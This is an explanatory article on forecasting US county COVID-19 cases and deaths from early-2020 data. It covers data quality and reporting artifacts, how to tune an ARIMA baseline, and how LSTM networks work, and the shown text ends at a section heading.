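# Recurrent neural networks and ARIMA baselines for forecasting county COVID-19 cases and deaths from the first weeks of data

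## The question and the county data of early 2020

Forecasting COVID-19 for a county means using past case and death counts to predict how many cases and deaths its health authorities will report over the coming days. In the spring of 2020 those counts went back only a few weeks, but some researchers trained recurrent neural networks on them and reported lower errors than they got from ARIMA, the standard statistical model for a single time series. The value of such a result depends on the quality of the counts, how carefully the researchers tuned the ARIMA model, and how they tested and scored the forecasts.

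Fazeli, Moatamed and Sarrafzadeh (2020), at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), made one such comparison in *Statistical Analytics and Regional Representation Learning for COVID-19 Pandemic Understanding*. Their early-epidemic experiments used counts from 1 March to 5 May 2020. The main task was to predict new daily deaths and cases in US counties over a window of 10 or 15 days. The nonprofit Response4Life used forecasts of about this length to work out which hospitals needed medical supplies. Those forecasts came from Altieri, Barter and colleagues (2020), who predicted each county's deaths up to 14 days ahead in *Curating a COVID-19 Data Repository and Forecasting County-Level Death Counts*.

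### The task and the two methods

The horizon of a forecast is the number of days it reaches ahead. A forecast of deaths for 15 May that uses data up to 5 May has a horizon of ten days. Errors grow quickly with the horizon. When Altieri and colleagues scored their best method on counties with at least ten recorded deaths, the median percentage error in cumulative deaths was about 8 percent at three days, 15 percent at seven and 26 percent at fourteen.

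ARIMA stands for autoregressive integrated moving average. The model replaces each value in a series with its change from the day before, repeating this step d times in all, until the result fluctuates around a steady level. It then predicts the next value as a weighted sum of the last p values and the last q forecast errors, hence the notation ARIMA(p,d,q). Analysts usually fit a separate model to each series, so a county-level comparison can require about three thousand small models.

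A recurrent neural network goes through a sequence one day at a time. At each step it updates a set of numbers that serves as its memory and computes the forecast from them. The network typically has thousands of adjustable weights, far too many to estimate from one county's few weeks of data, so researchers train a single network on all the counties together. They can also give it other inputs. Fazeli and colleagues added many, including mobility reports, demographic figures and the number of intensive-care beds.

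A baseline is a simpler method that a new forecasting method must beat to count as an improvement. ARIMA was a convenient baseline in 2020 because it needs only the series itself, has few parameters, and is quick to fit with ordinary statistical software. Other researchers had already applied it to COVID-19, and Fazeli and colleagues took one of their ARIMA settings from a paper on European case counts.

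An even simpler baseline is the naive forecast, which repeats the last observed value. *Short-Range Forecasting of COVID-19 During Early Onset* (Lynch and Gore, 2021) included it among seven methods tested on Virginia's early case counts. The forecast depends on whether the rule is applied to the running total or the daily count. If a county has 40 deaths in total, 4 of them reported yesterday, repeating the total gives a forecast of 40 for ten days ahead, which means no further deaths. Repeating the daily count gives 4 deaths every day, which brings the total to 80. Without a constant term, ARIMA(0,1,0) on the total produces the first forecast and ARIMA(0,2,0) on the total produces the second. A claim that a model beat the naive forecast therefore means little unless the reader knows which series the naive forecast repeated.

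### Many short series, most of them nearly empty

The United States has about 3,143 counties and county equivalents, though datasets differ in which ones they include. *Network Based Approach Estimating COVID-19 Spread Patterns* (2024) started with 3,223 units and kept 3,105 after excluding Alaska, Hawaii and the territories. Over the 66 days from 1 March to 5 May, 3,143 counties give roughly 207,000 daily values for deaths and as many for cases, which looks like a fairly large training set.

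Most of those values carry little information. Virginia, for example, has 133 counties and independent cities, so a full grid for the 47 days that Lynch and Gore studied, 7 March to 22 April, would hold 6,251 values. They had 3,464 because they started each county's series at its first reported case. Even after that first case, the counts were small. The naive forecast of the next day's total has an error equal to the number of new cases. Its median error was 0.67 cases, so the typical Virginia county was adding about one case a day or fewer.

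Deaths were sparser still, and very unevenly spread. In mid-April, according to Marianas Variety's *New York City posts sharp spike in coronavirus deaths*, the city's revised toll was 10,367 and the national toll was more than 28,300. The city's five counties therefore had over a third of the country's deaths. The other 3,138 counties averaged fewer than six deaths each over the whole epidemic up to that date, and hard-hit places in New Jersey, Michigan and elsewhere raised even that average.

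A forecaster therefore has thousands of series in which almost nothing happens and a handful with the steep rises everyone wants to predict. There is little to model in the flat series. When a county had fewer than three days of data, or its death total had not changed recently, the county-level exponential model of Altieri and colleagues defaulted to the naive forecast. The few large series strongly affect any average of errors. When Fazeli and colleagues left out the counties of New York State, the errors of both their network and their ARIMA model fell by well over half.

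### Who compiled the counts

No federal agency published a county series at the time. Clarkson (2023), in *Web-Based COVID-19 Dashboards and Trackers in the United States*, found that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) gave the public only state-level case counts through the fall of 2020, and that the CDC's own county tracker relied on USAFacts, a nonprofit that gathers government data. Researchers could get county data from four main sources: USAFacts, 1point3acres, The New York Times and Johns Hopkins University.

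The volunteer project 1point3acres, whose data Fazeli and colleagues used, began in January 2020. *CovidNet* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2020) describes its mixture of volunteer work, crowd-sourced reports and automated collection. The New York Times had dozens of journalists following news conferences and official data releases across several time zones. Johns Hopkins University's *COVID-19 Data Repository* lists 1point3acres among its sources, along with state and county health departments, so a study that cites Johns Hopkins and one that cites 1point3acres may rest partly on the same numbers. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub began collecting forecasts from many teams in a common format in April 2020. According to *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, its organizers scored death forecasts against the Johns Hopkins series.

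For most counties the choice of source made little difference. Altieri and colleagues compared the death counts of USAFacts and The New York Times and found that on any given day no more than 30 counties differed by over five deaths, although a few gaps exceeded 100. Timing probably explains part of the disagreement, since USAFacts collected its data mostly in the evening, Pacific time, and the newspaper updated throughout the day. Lynch and Gore cite a comparison that found none of the sources they considered clearly better.

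### Daily and cumulative counts

These compilers published cumulative counts, that is, all cases or deaths up to and including a given day. The daily count, also called the incident count, is the difference between two successive totals. If T(t) is the total on day t, then the new cases on that day are

N(t) = T(t) − T(t−1).

Subtracting each day's total from the next gives the daily counts, and adding those counts to the starting total recovers the later totals. Suppose a county's totals on five successive days are 10, 12, 12, 11 and 15. The daily counts are then 2, 0, −1 and 4. The −1 means that the county removed one case from its records, not that someone recovered. This subtraction is the same as differencing once in ARIMA, so a model with d = 1 fitted to the totals is in effect a model of the daily counts.

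The New York Times does not list a county until it has something to report, so a missing row means zero. Anyone using those files has to fill in the zeros before computing daily counts by subtraction, or the first reported cases will have no earlier value to subtract and will drop out of the daily series.

### Faults in the counts and their effect on a forecast

Testing was scarce, so case counts depended on a county's testing capacity as well as on how many people had the virus. If a county tripled its testing in a week, its case count would rise steeply even if infections were level, and a model given only the counts cannot distinguish more testing from more infections. This is a particular problem for a network trained on all counties at once, because the same count can represent very different outbreaks in counties with different access to tests. Altieri and colleagues chose to forecast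 deaths for this reason, though they noted that deaths were also undercounted.

*Oscillations in U.S. COVID-19 Incidence and Mortality Data* reports a 7.0-day cycle in both national cases and deaths, and attributes it to testing and reporting. In the USAFacts data, Altieri and colleagues found far fewer deaths on Sundays and Mondays than on other days. A naive forecast that starts from a Monday's death count will therefore tend to be too low for the rest of the week, and an ARIMA model that uses only the previous day or two has no term for the count seven days earlier. A model with a weekly term has only nine full weeks of data to learn it from. The pattern also varied by state. Of the 13 states studied in *Forecasting COVID-19 cases in US states using reconstructed incidence data*, most reported their highest case counts on Thursdays or Fridays, but Colorado and North Dakota peaked at the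 start of the week. When Altieri and colleagues added a weekday term to their two best models, the forecasts did not improve.

A common remedy is to average over the last seven days. This removes most of the weekly pattern, but the average is slow to reflect a change in the epidemic's direction. Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, supplies such averages for both the USAFacts and the Johns Hopkins data.

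Reports also arrived late, and the effect depends on which date the compiler assigns to each death. The New York Times used the day officials first announced it, so a daily count in that series mixes deaths from several earlier days, and a cleared backlog looks like a surge. New York City's *Confirmed and Probable COVID-19 Deaths* (2020) instead plots deaths by the day they occurred, with a warning that the latest days are incomplete. Such a series nearly always appears to fall at its end. A model that doesn't correct for this will predict a decline that disappears when the next week's reports are added.

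The largest disturbance came on 14 April 2020. Until then, New York City's official toll had included only people with a positive test. *Death toll soars after New York City counts 'probable' fatalities* (Matthews, Sisak and Villeneuve, 2020) reported that the city added 3,778 people who had probably had COVID-19 but died without a test. These deaths went back as far as 11 March, so a cumulative series that recorded them all on one day jumped by nearly 60 percent.

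One of the models of Altieri and colleagues fits a straight line to a county's last four cumulative death counts and extends it. If the last count contains an artificial jump of size J, the least-squares slope rises by 0.3J per day and the forecast for fourteen days later rises by 4.9J. With J = 3,778, that is about 18,500 extra deaths, when the true total had risen by only 3,778. Their published method blends this line with a second model and had the same problem. Its 14-day forecasts for 28 April had an average error of 91.9 deaths per county, or 29.5 with the jump removed by hand. (They attribute the addition to New York State, but it was the city's.) The seven-day forecasts went wrong a week earlier, on 21 April, so a single reporting decision damaged the scores for different horizons on different dates. A seven-day average would not have solved the problem, because it would have spread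 the jump over a week as 540 extra deaths a day, which looks much more like a real wave.

The newspaper's series has other breaks in the same month. Social Explorer's *COVID-19 Insights 2020*, which reproduces the notes to the data, mentions a large jump in New York City's deaths on 6 April, when The New York Times switched from city to state figures. Two days later, the newspaper began to assign New York State deaths to the county where people died instead of the county where they lived. This shifts recorded deaths toward counties with large hospitals even if the epidemic doesn't change.

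Corrections could also go downward. Delphi's *USAFacts Cases and Deaths* warns that they can produce negative daily counts, which a model cannot use if it takes logarithms or assumes a Poisson distribution (the usual one for counts). Setting negative counts to zero avoids this problem, but the daily counts then add up to more than the total (16 cases instead of 15 in the five-day example above). Compilers sometimes correct the earlier days instead, which leaves a cleaner series than forecasters had at the time. Altieri and colleagues found such revisions to the USAFacts death counts in only 2.1 percent of counties up to 21 June. Most of the very large revisions were upward, while the four largest reductions were all in Washington State, where officials had admitted errors.

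Not every entry in these files is a county. The New York Times combines the five boroughs of New York City, each of them a county, into one entry and leaves its FIPS code, the standard number that identifies a US county, blank. Analysts use these codes to join case counts to population or mobility data, and the join will drop the city with the most deaths in the country without warning. Keeping the city as one unit also means that an average of errors over counties counts New York once instead of five times. Altieri and colleagues chose USAFacts because it reports the boroughs separately. *Investigating associations between COVID-19 mortality and population-level health and socioeconomic indicators* took the five boroughs from USAFacts and used the newspaper's data for the rest of the country.

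Even the separate borough figures involve some guesswork. In the city's report covering events through 14 April, 1,959 of the 4,059 probable deaths still had incomplete records and were left out of the borough breakdown. USAFacts listed counts it could not place separately, and Delphi divides these evenly among the five counties. Staten Island therefore receives as many of the unplaced deaths as Queens, although the city's own confirmed figures were 350 deaths for Staten Island and 2,179 for Queens. County figures for smaller places were also incomplete. According to Delphi's *JHU Cases and Deaths*, Johns Hopkins reported several groups of Utah counties as single units and, as of June 2020, gave no county figures for Rhode Island.

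## Fitting and tuning an ARIMA baseline on a few weeks of counts

Holding back the last ten of the 66 days from 1 March to 5 May leaves 56 daily counts for each county, and fewer where the virus arrived late. ARIMA has so few parameters that software will usually return a fitted model even from a series this short. Whether that model is a serious baseline depends on several choices, some of which change the forecast far more than p and q do.

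### The equation

Let y(t) be the count on day t, and let z(t) be the same series after d rounds of differencing (taking day-to-day changes). An ARIMA(p,d,q) model is then

z(t) = c + φ1·z(t−1) + … + φp·z(t−p) + e(t) + θ1·e(t−1) + … + θq·e(t−q)

The φ terms are the autoregressive part. If φ1 is 0.5, half of yesterday's value of z carries over into today's. The error e(t) is the difference between the actual value of z on day t and the value predicted by the rest of the equation. The θ terms are the moving-average part, and they correct today's forecast for recent errors. The constant c is optional.

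Software picks the values of c, φ and θ that make the observed series most probable, usually assuming that the errors follow a bell curve of constant width. This assumption is a poor fit for a county that reports 0, 0, 1, 0 deaths. To forecast, the software sets future errors to zero, computes the next z, feeds it back into the equation to get the one after, and adds the differences back up to recover y.

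### One order, different forecasts

Fazeli and colleagues used a fixed ARIMA(1,2,0) model alongside their tuned ARIMA model. Suppose a county's cumulative deaths on five days are 2, 5, 10, 18 and 30, and take φ1 = 0.5 with no constant. The daily deaths are 3, 5, 8 and 12, and the changes in daily deaths are 2, 3 and 4. The model forecasts each change as half the previous one, so the next changes are 2, 1 and 0.5. Daily deaths become 14, 15 and 15.5, and the totals become 44, 59 and 74.5. Later changes shrink toward zero, so daily deaths level off near 16.

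Differencing the daily series 3, 5, 8, 12 twice leaves 1 and 1, which the same model halves to 0.5, 0.25 and so on. The forecast daily deaths are now 16.5, 21.25 and 26.1 on the first three days, and they keep rising by nearly five a day to about 61 on day 10.

Adding a constant can also make a large difference to the forecast. The changes in daily deaths averaged 3, and with c = 1.5, the first model's forecast changes settle at that average instead of at zero.

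| ARIMA(1,2,0) with φ1 = 0.5 | Daily deaths, day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 10 | Total by day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to totals, no constant | 14 | 15 | 15.5 | 16 | 186 |
| Fitted to totals, c = 1.5 | 15.5 | 18.75 | 21.9 | 43 | 324 |
| Fitted to daily counts, no constant | 16.5 | 21.25 | 26.1 | 61 | 416 |

The long-run shape of the forecast depends on d and whether the model includes a constant. According to R-bloggers' *Constants and ARIMA models in R*, the forecast from a model without a constant settles at a fixed level when d = 1 and on a straight line when d = 2. With a constant, it follows a straight line when d = 1 and a quadratic curve when d = 2. φ and θ do not change this general shape, but they affect how the forecast approaches it and, without a constant, the level or slope at which it settles.

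Daily counts are the first difference of cumulative totals, so ARIMA(1,2,0) on totals is the same model as ARIMA(1,1,0) on daily counts. Anyone who borrows an order from a study of cumulative counts has to lower d by one before applying it to daily counts. Fazeli and colleagues forecast daily deaths and cases, but they do not say in their description of the baseline which series they fitted it to.

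### Tuning in order

George Box and Gwilym Jenkins popularised ARIMA in a 1970 textbook, and their steps for fitting a model are still the usual ones. Holmes (2023), in *Fitting and Selecting ARIMA models*, lists them as testing for stationarity, differencing, choosing p and q, estimating the coefficients and checking the residuals. With epidemic counts, the forecaster first has to decide which series to model and whether to take logarithms.

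Counts that grow by a fixed percentage each day form a straight line on a log scale, where day-to-day fluctuations are also more even in size. Because the logarithm of zero is undefined, analysts usually add 1 to every count first. This has little effect on growth rates in a county with 500 cases but badly distorts them in a county with 2.

The choice of d also matters more on the log scale. In the example, deaths rose by two thirds on the last day. ARIMA(1,1,0) with φ1 = 0.5 on the logarithm of the totals halves the growth rate every day, and the total levels off at about 50. Under ARIMA(1,2,0), the growth rate settles at around 54 percent a day, and the total reaches roughly 2,480 by day 10. Explosive forecasts like this in a few counties can dominate the average error, so researchers can reasonably cap growth or rule out d = 2 on the log scale, provided they fix the rule before looking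 at the test data.

**The stationarity test.** A series is stationary if it fluctuates around a steady level with a steady spread. The augmented Dickey-Fuller (ADF) test looks for one kind of departure from this, a series that wanders with no level to return to. It fits the regression

Δy(t) = a + γ·y(t−1) + β1·Δy(t−1) + … + βk·Δy(t−k) + e(t)

where Δy(t) is the day's change. If the series has a level to return to, high values tend to precede falls and γ is negative. The test starts from the assumption that γ = 0, and the analyst differences the series unless the data clearly contradict it. Then the analyst runs the test again on the differenced series.

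A short series rarely gives clear evidence against a hypothesis. Arltová and Fedorová (2016), in *Selection of Unit Root Test on the Basis of Length*, simulated stationary series in which each value depended on the one before, and counted how often the test correctly identified them as stationary. With 25 observations, it was right about 70 percent of the time at best, when the autoregressive coefficient was close to zero, and less than half the time once the coefficient passed 0.3. With 50 observations, the test was nearly always right for coefficients below 0.2, and with 100 it was reliable up to 0.6.

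The k lagged changes also use up data. Arltová and Fedorová quote a common rule that sets the maximum k at 12(T/100)^¼, where T is the number of observations. For 30 days that is eight lags, which leaves 21 usable days to estimate ten coefficients. A short county series is therefore likely to be differenced once too often, which changes the shape of the forecast. The KPSS test assumes the series is stationary unless the data show otherwise, so weak evidence leads to fewer differences instead. Running both tests takes little time, and if they disagree, the analyst can see that the data are not enough to determine d.

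**Comparing orders.** A model with more coefficients always fits past data at least as well, so the comparison needs a penalty. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is

AIC = −2 log L + 2K

where L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model, and K is the number of estimated parameters: p + q, plus one for the error variance, plus one more if there is a constant. The analyst fits each candidate and keeps the one with the lowest AIC. Values are comparable only between models of the same differenced series, which is why d has to come first.

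For short series, *8.6 Estimation and order selection* gives a corrected criterion, AICc, which adds 2K(K+1)/(T−K−1) to AIC. With 30 observations, the correction is only 0.4 for a model with one autoregressive term and no constant. It rises to 6.9 for p = q = 3 with a constant, enough to rule out many overfitted models that plain AIC would select.

Even so, the automatically selected order is unreliable. freerangestats.info's *Success rates of automated ARIMA fitting* (2015) generated series from a model with one autoregressive term of 0.5 and ran R's auto.arima on 500 of them at each length. It recovered the true model in 29 percent of the series with 20 observations, 35 percent with 40 and 39 percent with 80. The rate was still only 41 percent with 10,240 observations.

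Choosing the wrong p or q often does little harm to forecasts. In *5.8 Estimating the ARMA orders*, the procedure identified a model with two autoregressive terms in only 22 of 100 series, but the second coefficient was just 0.1, and the 71 series that got a single term lost very little. *The Problem of the SARIMA Model Selection for the Forecasting Purpose* (Arlt, Trcka and Arltová, 2017) compared selection by AIC with a procedure that relied more on diagnostic tests, using simulations of 14,641 processes. AIC found a valid model 67 percent of the time and the other procedure 51 percent, yet in 58 percent of the processes their forecast errors were within 1 percent of each other. The models were fitted to 126 observations, about twice as many as a county had in May 2020. Still, a researcher with limited time would do better to spend it on choosing the target series, whether to take logarithms,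 the value of d and whether to include a constant than on a wider search over p and q.

Software may also decide whether to include a constant. According to R Documentation's *ARIMA {fable}*, that package uses the information criterion to do so unless the user specifies the choice. Two neighbouring counties with the same ARIMA(1,1,0) on daily counts could then get forecasts as different as those in the first two rows of the table above.

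If an ARIMA model has captured the day-to-day dependence in the counts, its residuals should be uncorrelated. The Ljung-Box test checks whether their correlations at several lags are jointly larger than chance would produce. The main lag to check in a county series is seven days, where a remaining correlation points to the weekly reporting cycle. But chance alone produces correlations of up to about 0.36 in either direction with 30 residuals, and up to about 0.25 with 60, so a model fitted to a short series can pass this check even if its residuals still contain a substantial weekly pattern.

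The standard error of a single autoregressive coefficient φ estimated from n observations is roughly √((1−φ²)/n). For φ = 0.5 and 30 observations, this is 0.16, so a 95 percent interval runs from about 0.19 to 0.81. In the first version of the worked example, daily deaths would level off at 13 with the lower value and at 29 with the upper one.

There is no agreed minimum series length for fitting an ARIMA model. *Comparison of ARIMA and LSTM for prediction of hemorrhagic fever* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2022) cites a requirement of at least 50 observations. The textbook section *12.7 Forecasting very short time series* rejects such rules, including the popular minimum of 30, because the number needed depends on how many parameters the model has and how noisy the data are. The second view fits county data better, because fifty days of counts that include forty zeros contain much less information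 than fifty days from Queens.

### Counties with no deaths, or one

An ARIMA model can't be fitted properly to a county with no deaths. Every difference is zero, so the estimated error variance is zero and the likelihood has no finite maximum. Depending on the software, the attempt produces an error message or a meaningless fit. The researcher has to supply a forecast, normally zero, and should report how many counties received it. Dropping those counties from ARIMA's average but not the network's would bias the comparison against ARIMA, since they are the easiest to forecast.

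ARIMA(1,2,0) can be fitted to a county with only one death, but the coefficient then reflects the differencing and contains no information about the epidemic. If the county's total goes from 0 to 1 and stays there, its second differences are all zero except for a 1 followed by a −1. A least-squares fit gives φ1 = −0.5 whichever day the death occurred, unless it fell at the very end of the series.

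### Where ARIMA(1,2,0) came from

Fazeli and colleagues took their fixed order from Kufel's *ARIMA-based forecasting of the dynamics of confirmed Covid-19 cases* (2020), a study of cumulative case counts in 32 European countries. Kufel fitted each country's series up to each of six end dates, from 15 March to 24 May, and forecast the following seven days. He set d = 2, partly because of ADF tests, and compared values of p and q from 0 to 3 by AIC. ARIMA(1,2,0) had the lowest AIC in over 80 percent of the fits, so he used it for every country and date.

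According to Kufel, other orders had a lower AIC in small samples, in series with outliers, and when the selected model forecast a falling cumulative total. These exceptions matter for anyone applying the order to counties, because county data usually have small samples and outliers.

His results also show how unstable a short fit can be at the national level. Germany's coefficient was −0.61 with data to 15 March, −0.19 two weeks later and 0.01 two weeks after that. The first fit had 49 observations, many from weeks with hardly any cases, and its seven-day forecasts of the total were off by 29 percent on average. The error for the United Kingdom from the same date was 51 percent. By 12 April both errors were below 3 percent, partly because the cumulative totals were larger and growing more slowly in percentage terms. With totals that large, a small percentage error can still mean a large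 error in daily cases.

An estimate of φ1 near −0.5 in an ARIMA(1,2,0) on totals is a typical sign of one difference too many. When daily counts fluctuate at random around a steady level, a rise tends to be followed by a fall, and the correlation between successive changes is −0.5. In Kufel's fits to data up to 24 May, 16 of the 32 coefficients lie between −0.6 and −0.4. He justifies the second difference by the changing variance of daily cases, but the ADF test does not test for changing variance, and the usual remedy is to take logarithms.

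With φ1 = −0.5 and no constant, the daily forecast settles at two thirds of the last daily count plus one third of the one before. This is tolerable for a country with thousands of cases a day, but a county's death forecast can depend heavily on the day deaths are reported. If a county reports no deaths one day and three the next, the forecast settles at two deaths a day, or about 20 over ten days. If the same three deaths had been reported one day earlier, with none on the last day, the ten-day forecast would be about 10. If they had been reported two days earlier, it would be zero. An average over the last week or two would be much less sensitive to the day a coroner's office reported the deaths.

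Kufel also included a constant, which he interprets as the daily increase in new cases. For Germany at the end of March it was 76, so the forecast daily count rose by about that many each day. R's auto.arima leaves the constant out when d = 2, so copying the order into different software may produce a different forecast from the one Kufel tested.

### How much tuning the baseline received

Baselines labeled "ARIMA" in a results table can differ greatly in quality. The weakest use a fixed order taken from elsewhere, such as ARIMA(1,2,0). The software still estimates the coefficient φ1 separately for each county, but nobody has checked that the order suits the data.

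It is better to choose one order for all counties, for instance by summing each candidate's AIC over every county that can be fitted, with the same d throughout. An order chosen from thousands of short series is much more stable than one chosen from a single series, but Los Angeles then gets the same order as a county with two deaths.

Choosing an order for each county separately allows for such differences. With Kufel's range of p and q, there are 16 candidates for each of 3,143 counties, or about 50,000 fits, which is feasible on an ordinary computer. But much of the variation in the selected orders will be noise. None of these options is clearly best in advance, so a careful study would try all of them on earlier dates and use the best one in the test.

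Fazeli and colleagues say they used ADF tests and AIC to find the best ARIMA model "in each scenario". By "scenario" they may mean a county, or a combination of target and forecast window such as ten-day deaths. In their July 2020 test, the tuned model's errors were 41 to 58 percent lower than those of the fixed-order model.

### Making the baseline stronger

A network that also uses mobility and demographic data, and trains on every county at once, has advantages unrelated to recurrence. A fair comparison gives ARIMA some of those advantages too.

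Weekly terms are the simplest addition. A seasonal ARIMA model can include the value from seven days earlier or subtract it from today's count. Subtracting it loses seven observations, which leaves 23 out of 30. Indicator variables for the days of the week add six coefficients instead. Either approach uses up much of a single county's limited data. Estimating one weekly pattern for a whole state and removing it from each county's series before fitting uses less. Kufel noticed weekly cycles in several countries but rejected a weekly term, arguing that the cycles were only a by-product of the model's approximate fit.

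An ARIMA model can include outside variables through a regression, with the ARIMA terms describing what the regression leaves unexplained. A ten-day forecast then needs values of those variables for the next ten days, which are not yet available for mobility. Lagging mobility by at least ten days solves this. Demographic figures and hospital capacity do not change over a few weeks, so differencing removes them and they cannot help a model of one county. They are useful only in a model that compares counties.

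Pooling the counties is probably the most valuable addition to the baseline. Estimating one autoregressive coefficient from 100 counties with 30 days each, instead of from a single county, would reduce its standard error from 0.16 to about 0.016 if the counties were independent. They are not, so the real gain is smaller. The series need a common scale first, such as logarithms or rates per resident, or the largest counties will determine the coefficient. Altieri and colleagues took a similar approach with exponential models. They fitted a separate model to each county, a shared model to all counties, and further versions that added data from neighbouring counties or demographics. If a pooled network beats separate ARIMA models but not a pooled ARIMA model, the improvement came from the pooling.

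Pooling only similar counties might help more, but similarity is hard to measure in such sparse data. When *Ensemble Machine Learning Methods for Modeling COVID19 Deaths* (2020) grouped counties by the shape of their death curves, standard clustering methods put nearly all of them into one large cluster, whatever the settings. The study had to describe the curves by how much deaths changed over different intervals instead. *Autoregressive Mixture Models for Serial Correlation Clustering of Time Series Data* (2020) used 151 days of data to group Pennsylvania's 67 counties by how strongly each day's cases correlated with those of previous days. One of its two methods mostly separated large counties from small ones, but Philadelphia was grouped with the rural counties. The city did not report cases at weekends, and the gaps weakened the correlations in its data.

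## Training a recurrent network on a few weeks of counts

A recurrent network has too many weights to learn from one county's 56 daily counts. To get more training data, Fazeli and colleagues pooled the counties, and a group at the University of Maine also tried simulated epidemics.

### Inside an LSTM

A recurrent network's memory is called its hidden state. In the simplest version, the new state is a weighted sum of the old state and the day's input, passed through a function that keeps it within fixed limits. Training works backwards from the forecast errors through every day of the sequence and corrects the weights. Over long sequences these corrections tend to shrink toward zero or grow out of control, so the simple network has trouble learning from events far in the past.

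Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the long short-term memory network (LSTM) in 1997 to deal with this problem. It has a second list of numbers, the cell state, which serves as its long-term memory. Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara (2019), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting*, set out its equations. With x(t) for the input on day t, h(t) for the hidden state and C(t) for the cell state, they are

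f(t) = σ(Wf·h(t−1) + Vf·x(t) + bf)

i(t) = σ(Wi·h(t−1) + Vi·x(t) + bi)

g(t) = tanh(Wg·h(t−1) + Vg·x(t) + bg)

C(t) = f(t)⊙C(t−1) + i(t)⊙g(t)

o(t) = σ(Wo·h(t−1) + Vo·x(t) + bo)

h(t) = o(t)⊙tanh(C(t))

The W and V terms are tables of weights and the b terms are constants. Training sets all of them, and they stay the same for every day of the sequence. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

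The forget gate f(t) is the fraction of each memory entry that the cell keeps. The candidate g(t) is new information from the day's input, and the input gate i(t) is the fraction of it that enters the memory. The output gate o(t) controls how much of the updated memory appears in the hidden state. A final layer computes the forecast from the hidden state.

Suppose one entry of the cell state is 0.6, the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate is 0.5 and the candidate is 0.8. The new entry is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.94. With an output gate of 0.7, the hidden state is 0.7 × tanh(0.94), or about 0.51. If the forget gate stayed at 0.9, 23 percent of the original entry would remain after two weeks of daily counts, whereas at 0.5 less than 1 percent would remain after one week.

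An LSTM recomputes its gates each day from the input and the hidden state, so the share of yesterday's value that it carries over depends on the data, whereas in an ARIMA model that share is a fixed φ. The LSTM can therefore respond differently to a rise from 2 deaths to 4 than to a rise from 200 to 400, provided its training data include enough examples of both.

The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a simpler design from 2014. It has no separate cell state and only two gates. The reset gate controls how much of the old hidden state goes into the candidate g(t), and the update gate u(t) mixes the candidate with the old state:

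h(t) = u(t)⊙g(t) + (1 − u(t))⊙h(t−1)

A GRU has three sets of weights and an LSTM has four, so a GRU with the same state size is a quarter smaller. Hewamalage and colleagues cite a study of electricity demand in which the two performed about equally well, and the simplest recurrent network was comparable and faster to train. A forecaster who feeds in two weeks of county counts at a time has little use for a long memory, so the choice of design probably matters less than the choice of training data.

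### From a window of days to a forecast

To train the network, the researcher cuts each series into examples that pair a window of input days with the days that immediately follow. Each example starts one day after the previous one. Hewamalage and colleagues made the input window 1.25 times as long as either the forecast or the seasonal cycle. Using the forecast length, a ten-day forecast needs about 13 days of input. A county with 56 days of counts then yields 34 examples, but consecutive examples share all but one of their days, and only two examples fit into the series without overlapping.

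A recursive forecaster produces ten days of forecasts by predicting one day, feeding the prediction back in as if it were data, and predicting the next, as ARIMA does. Errors then build up, so a model that overestimates daily growth by 3 percent is 34 percent too high by day ten. A direct forecaster avoids this feedback by using a separate model for each of the ten days. A third approach uses a single network to output all ten days at once. Hewamalage and colleagues chose this approach partly because an earlier comparison of five strategies for forecasting daily withdrawals from British cash machines had found that predicting several days at once worked best.

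Another common design has two recurrent networks. The encoder reads the past days' counts, and the decoder starts from the encoder's final state and produces the forecast one day at a time. During training, the decoder receives the true value for each previous day. In use, it receives its own forecast for the previous day instead, so errors can accumulate here too.

The counts also need rescaling because σ and tanh are nearly flat for large inputs (tanh(5) is already 0.9999), and the network could otherwise hardly distinguish 5 deaths from 500. One option is to divide each county's series by its mean and take logarithms. The mean has to come from the training days alone, and a county with no deaths needs separate treatment because its mean is zero. Alternatively, the researcher can take logarithms first and subtract the input window's last value from every value in the example. The network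 then predicts growth since the last known day, which is similar to differencing in ARIMA.

### Two thousand weights and 56 counts

An LSTM with one input and a hidden state of 20 numbers has 4 × (20 × 20 + 20 + 20) = 1,760 weights. A final layer that turns the state into ten daily forecasts adds 210. If this network were fitted to a single county, it would have 35 weights for every daily count, enough to reproduce the past counts and their noise almost perfectly.

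Researchers can limit this overfitting by penalising large weights, adding random noise to the inputs, or switching off a random share of the network's units at each training step (dropout). They can also hold back the last few days as validation data and stop training when the error on those days stops falling. Holding back ten days to match a ten-day forecast leaves 46 of the 56 days for training. Hewamalage and colleagues used the held-back days to tune the network's settings, then retrained it on the whole series. Because a network's forecasts also depend on its random starting weights, they trained each network from ten different starting points and took the median forecast.

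These measures help, but methods with few parameters still have an advantage when data are scarce. In *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting*, Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2019) measured how this advantage changes with the length of the series. They cut 90 series from fields such as health care, physics and economics to 1,000 observations each. They fitted ten methods to the first 18 observations and forecast the next value, then added that value to the training data and repeated this to the end of the series. Five were statistical methods, including ARIMA, exponential smoothing and a seasonal naive forecast. The other five were machine-learning methods, such as random forests, which predicted each value from the ten before it. At each step they ranked the methods from 1 (best) to 10 and averaged the ranks over the 90 series.

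The statistical methods ranked better on training sets of up to about 144 observations, and the machine-learning methods ranked better on larger ones. Averaged over all lengths, a rule-based regression method had the best rank, 5.11, followed by ARIMA at 5.26 and the seasonal naive forecast at 6.28. In forecasts of the next 18 values instead of one, the machine-learning methods never clearly outranked the statistical ones. The two groups became roughly equal if the seasonal naive forecast was excluded, and ARIMA had the best average rank, 4.77. Cerqueira and colleagues suggest that machine learning may need more data for longer horizons, or that their recursive forecasts put it at a disadvantage.

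A county series of 56 days, with a horizon of 10 or 15 days, is well within the range where the statistical methods did better. But the experiment included no neural networks, and one of the machine-learning methods was a linear regression with a penalty on its coefficients, which is close to an autoregressive model. Each model was also trained on only one series. The results are a strong argument against training a separate flexible model for each county, but they don't show whether a flexible model trained on all counties can beat ARIMA.

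### One network for all counties

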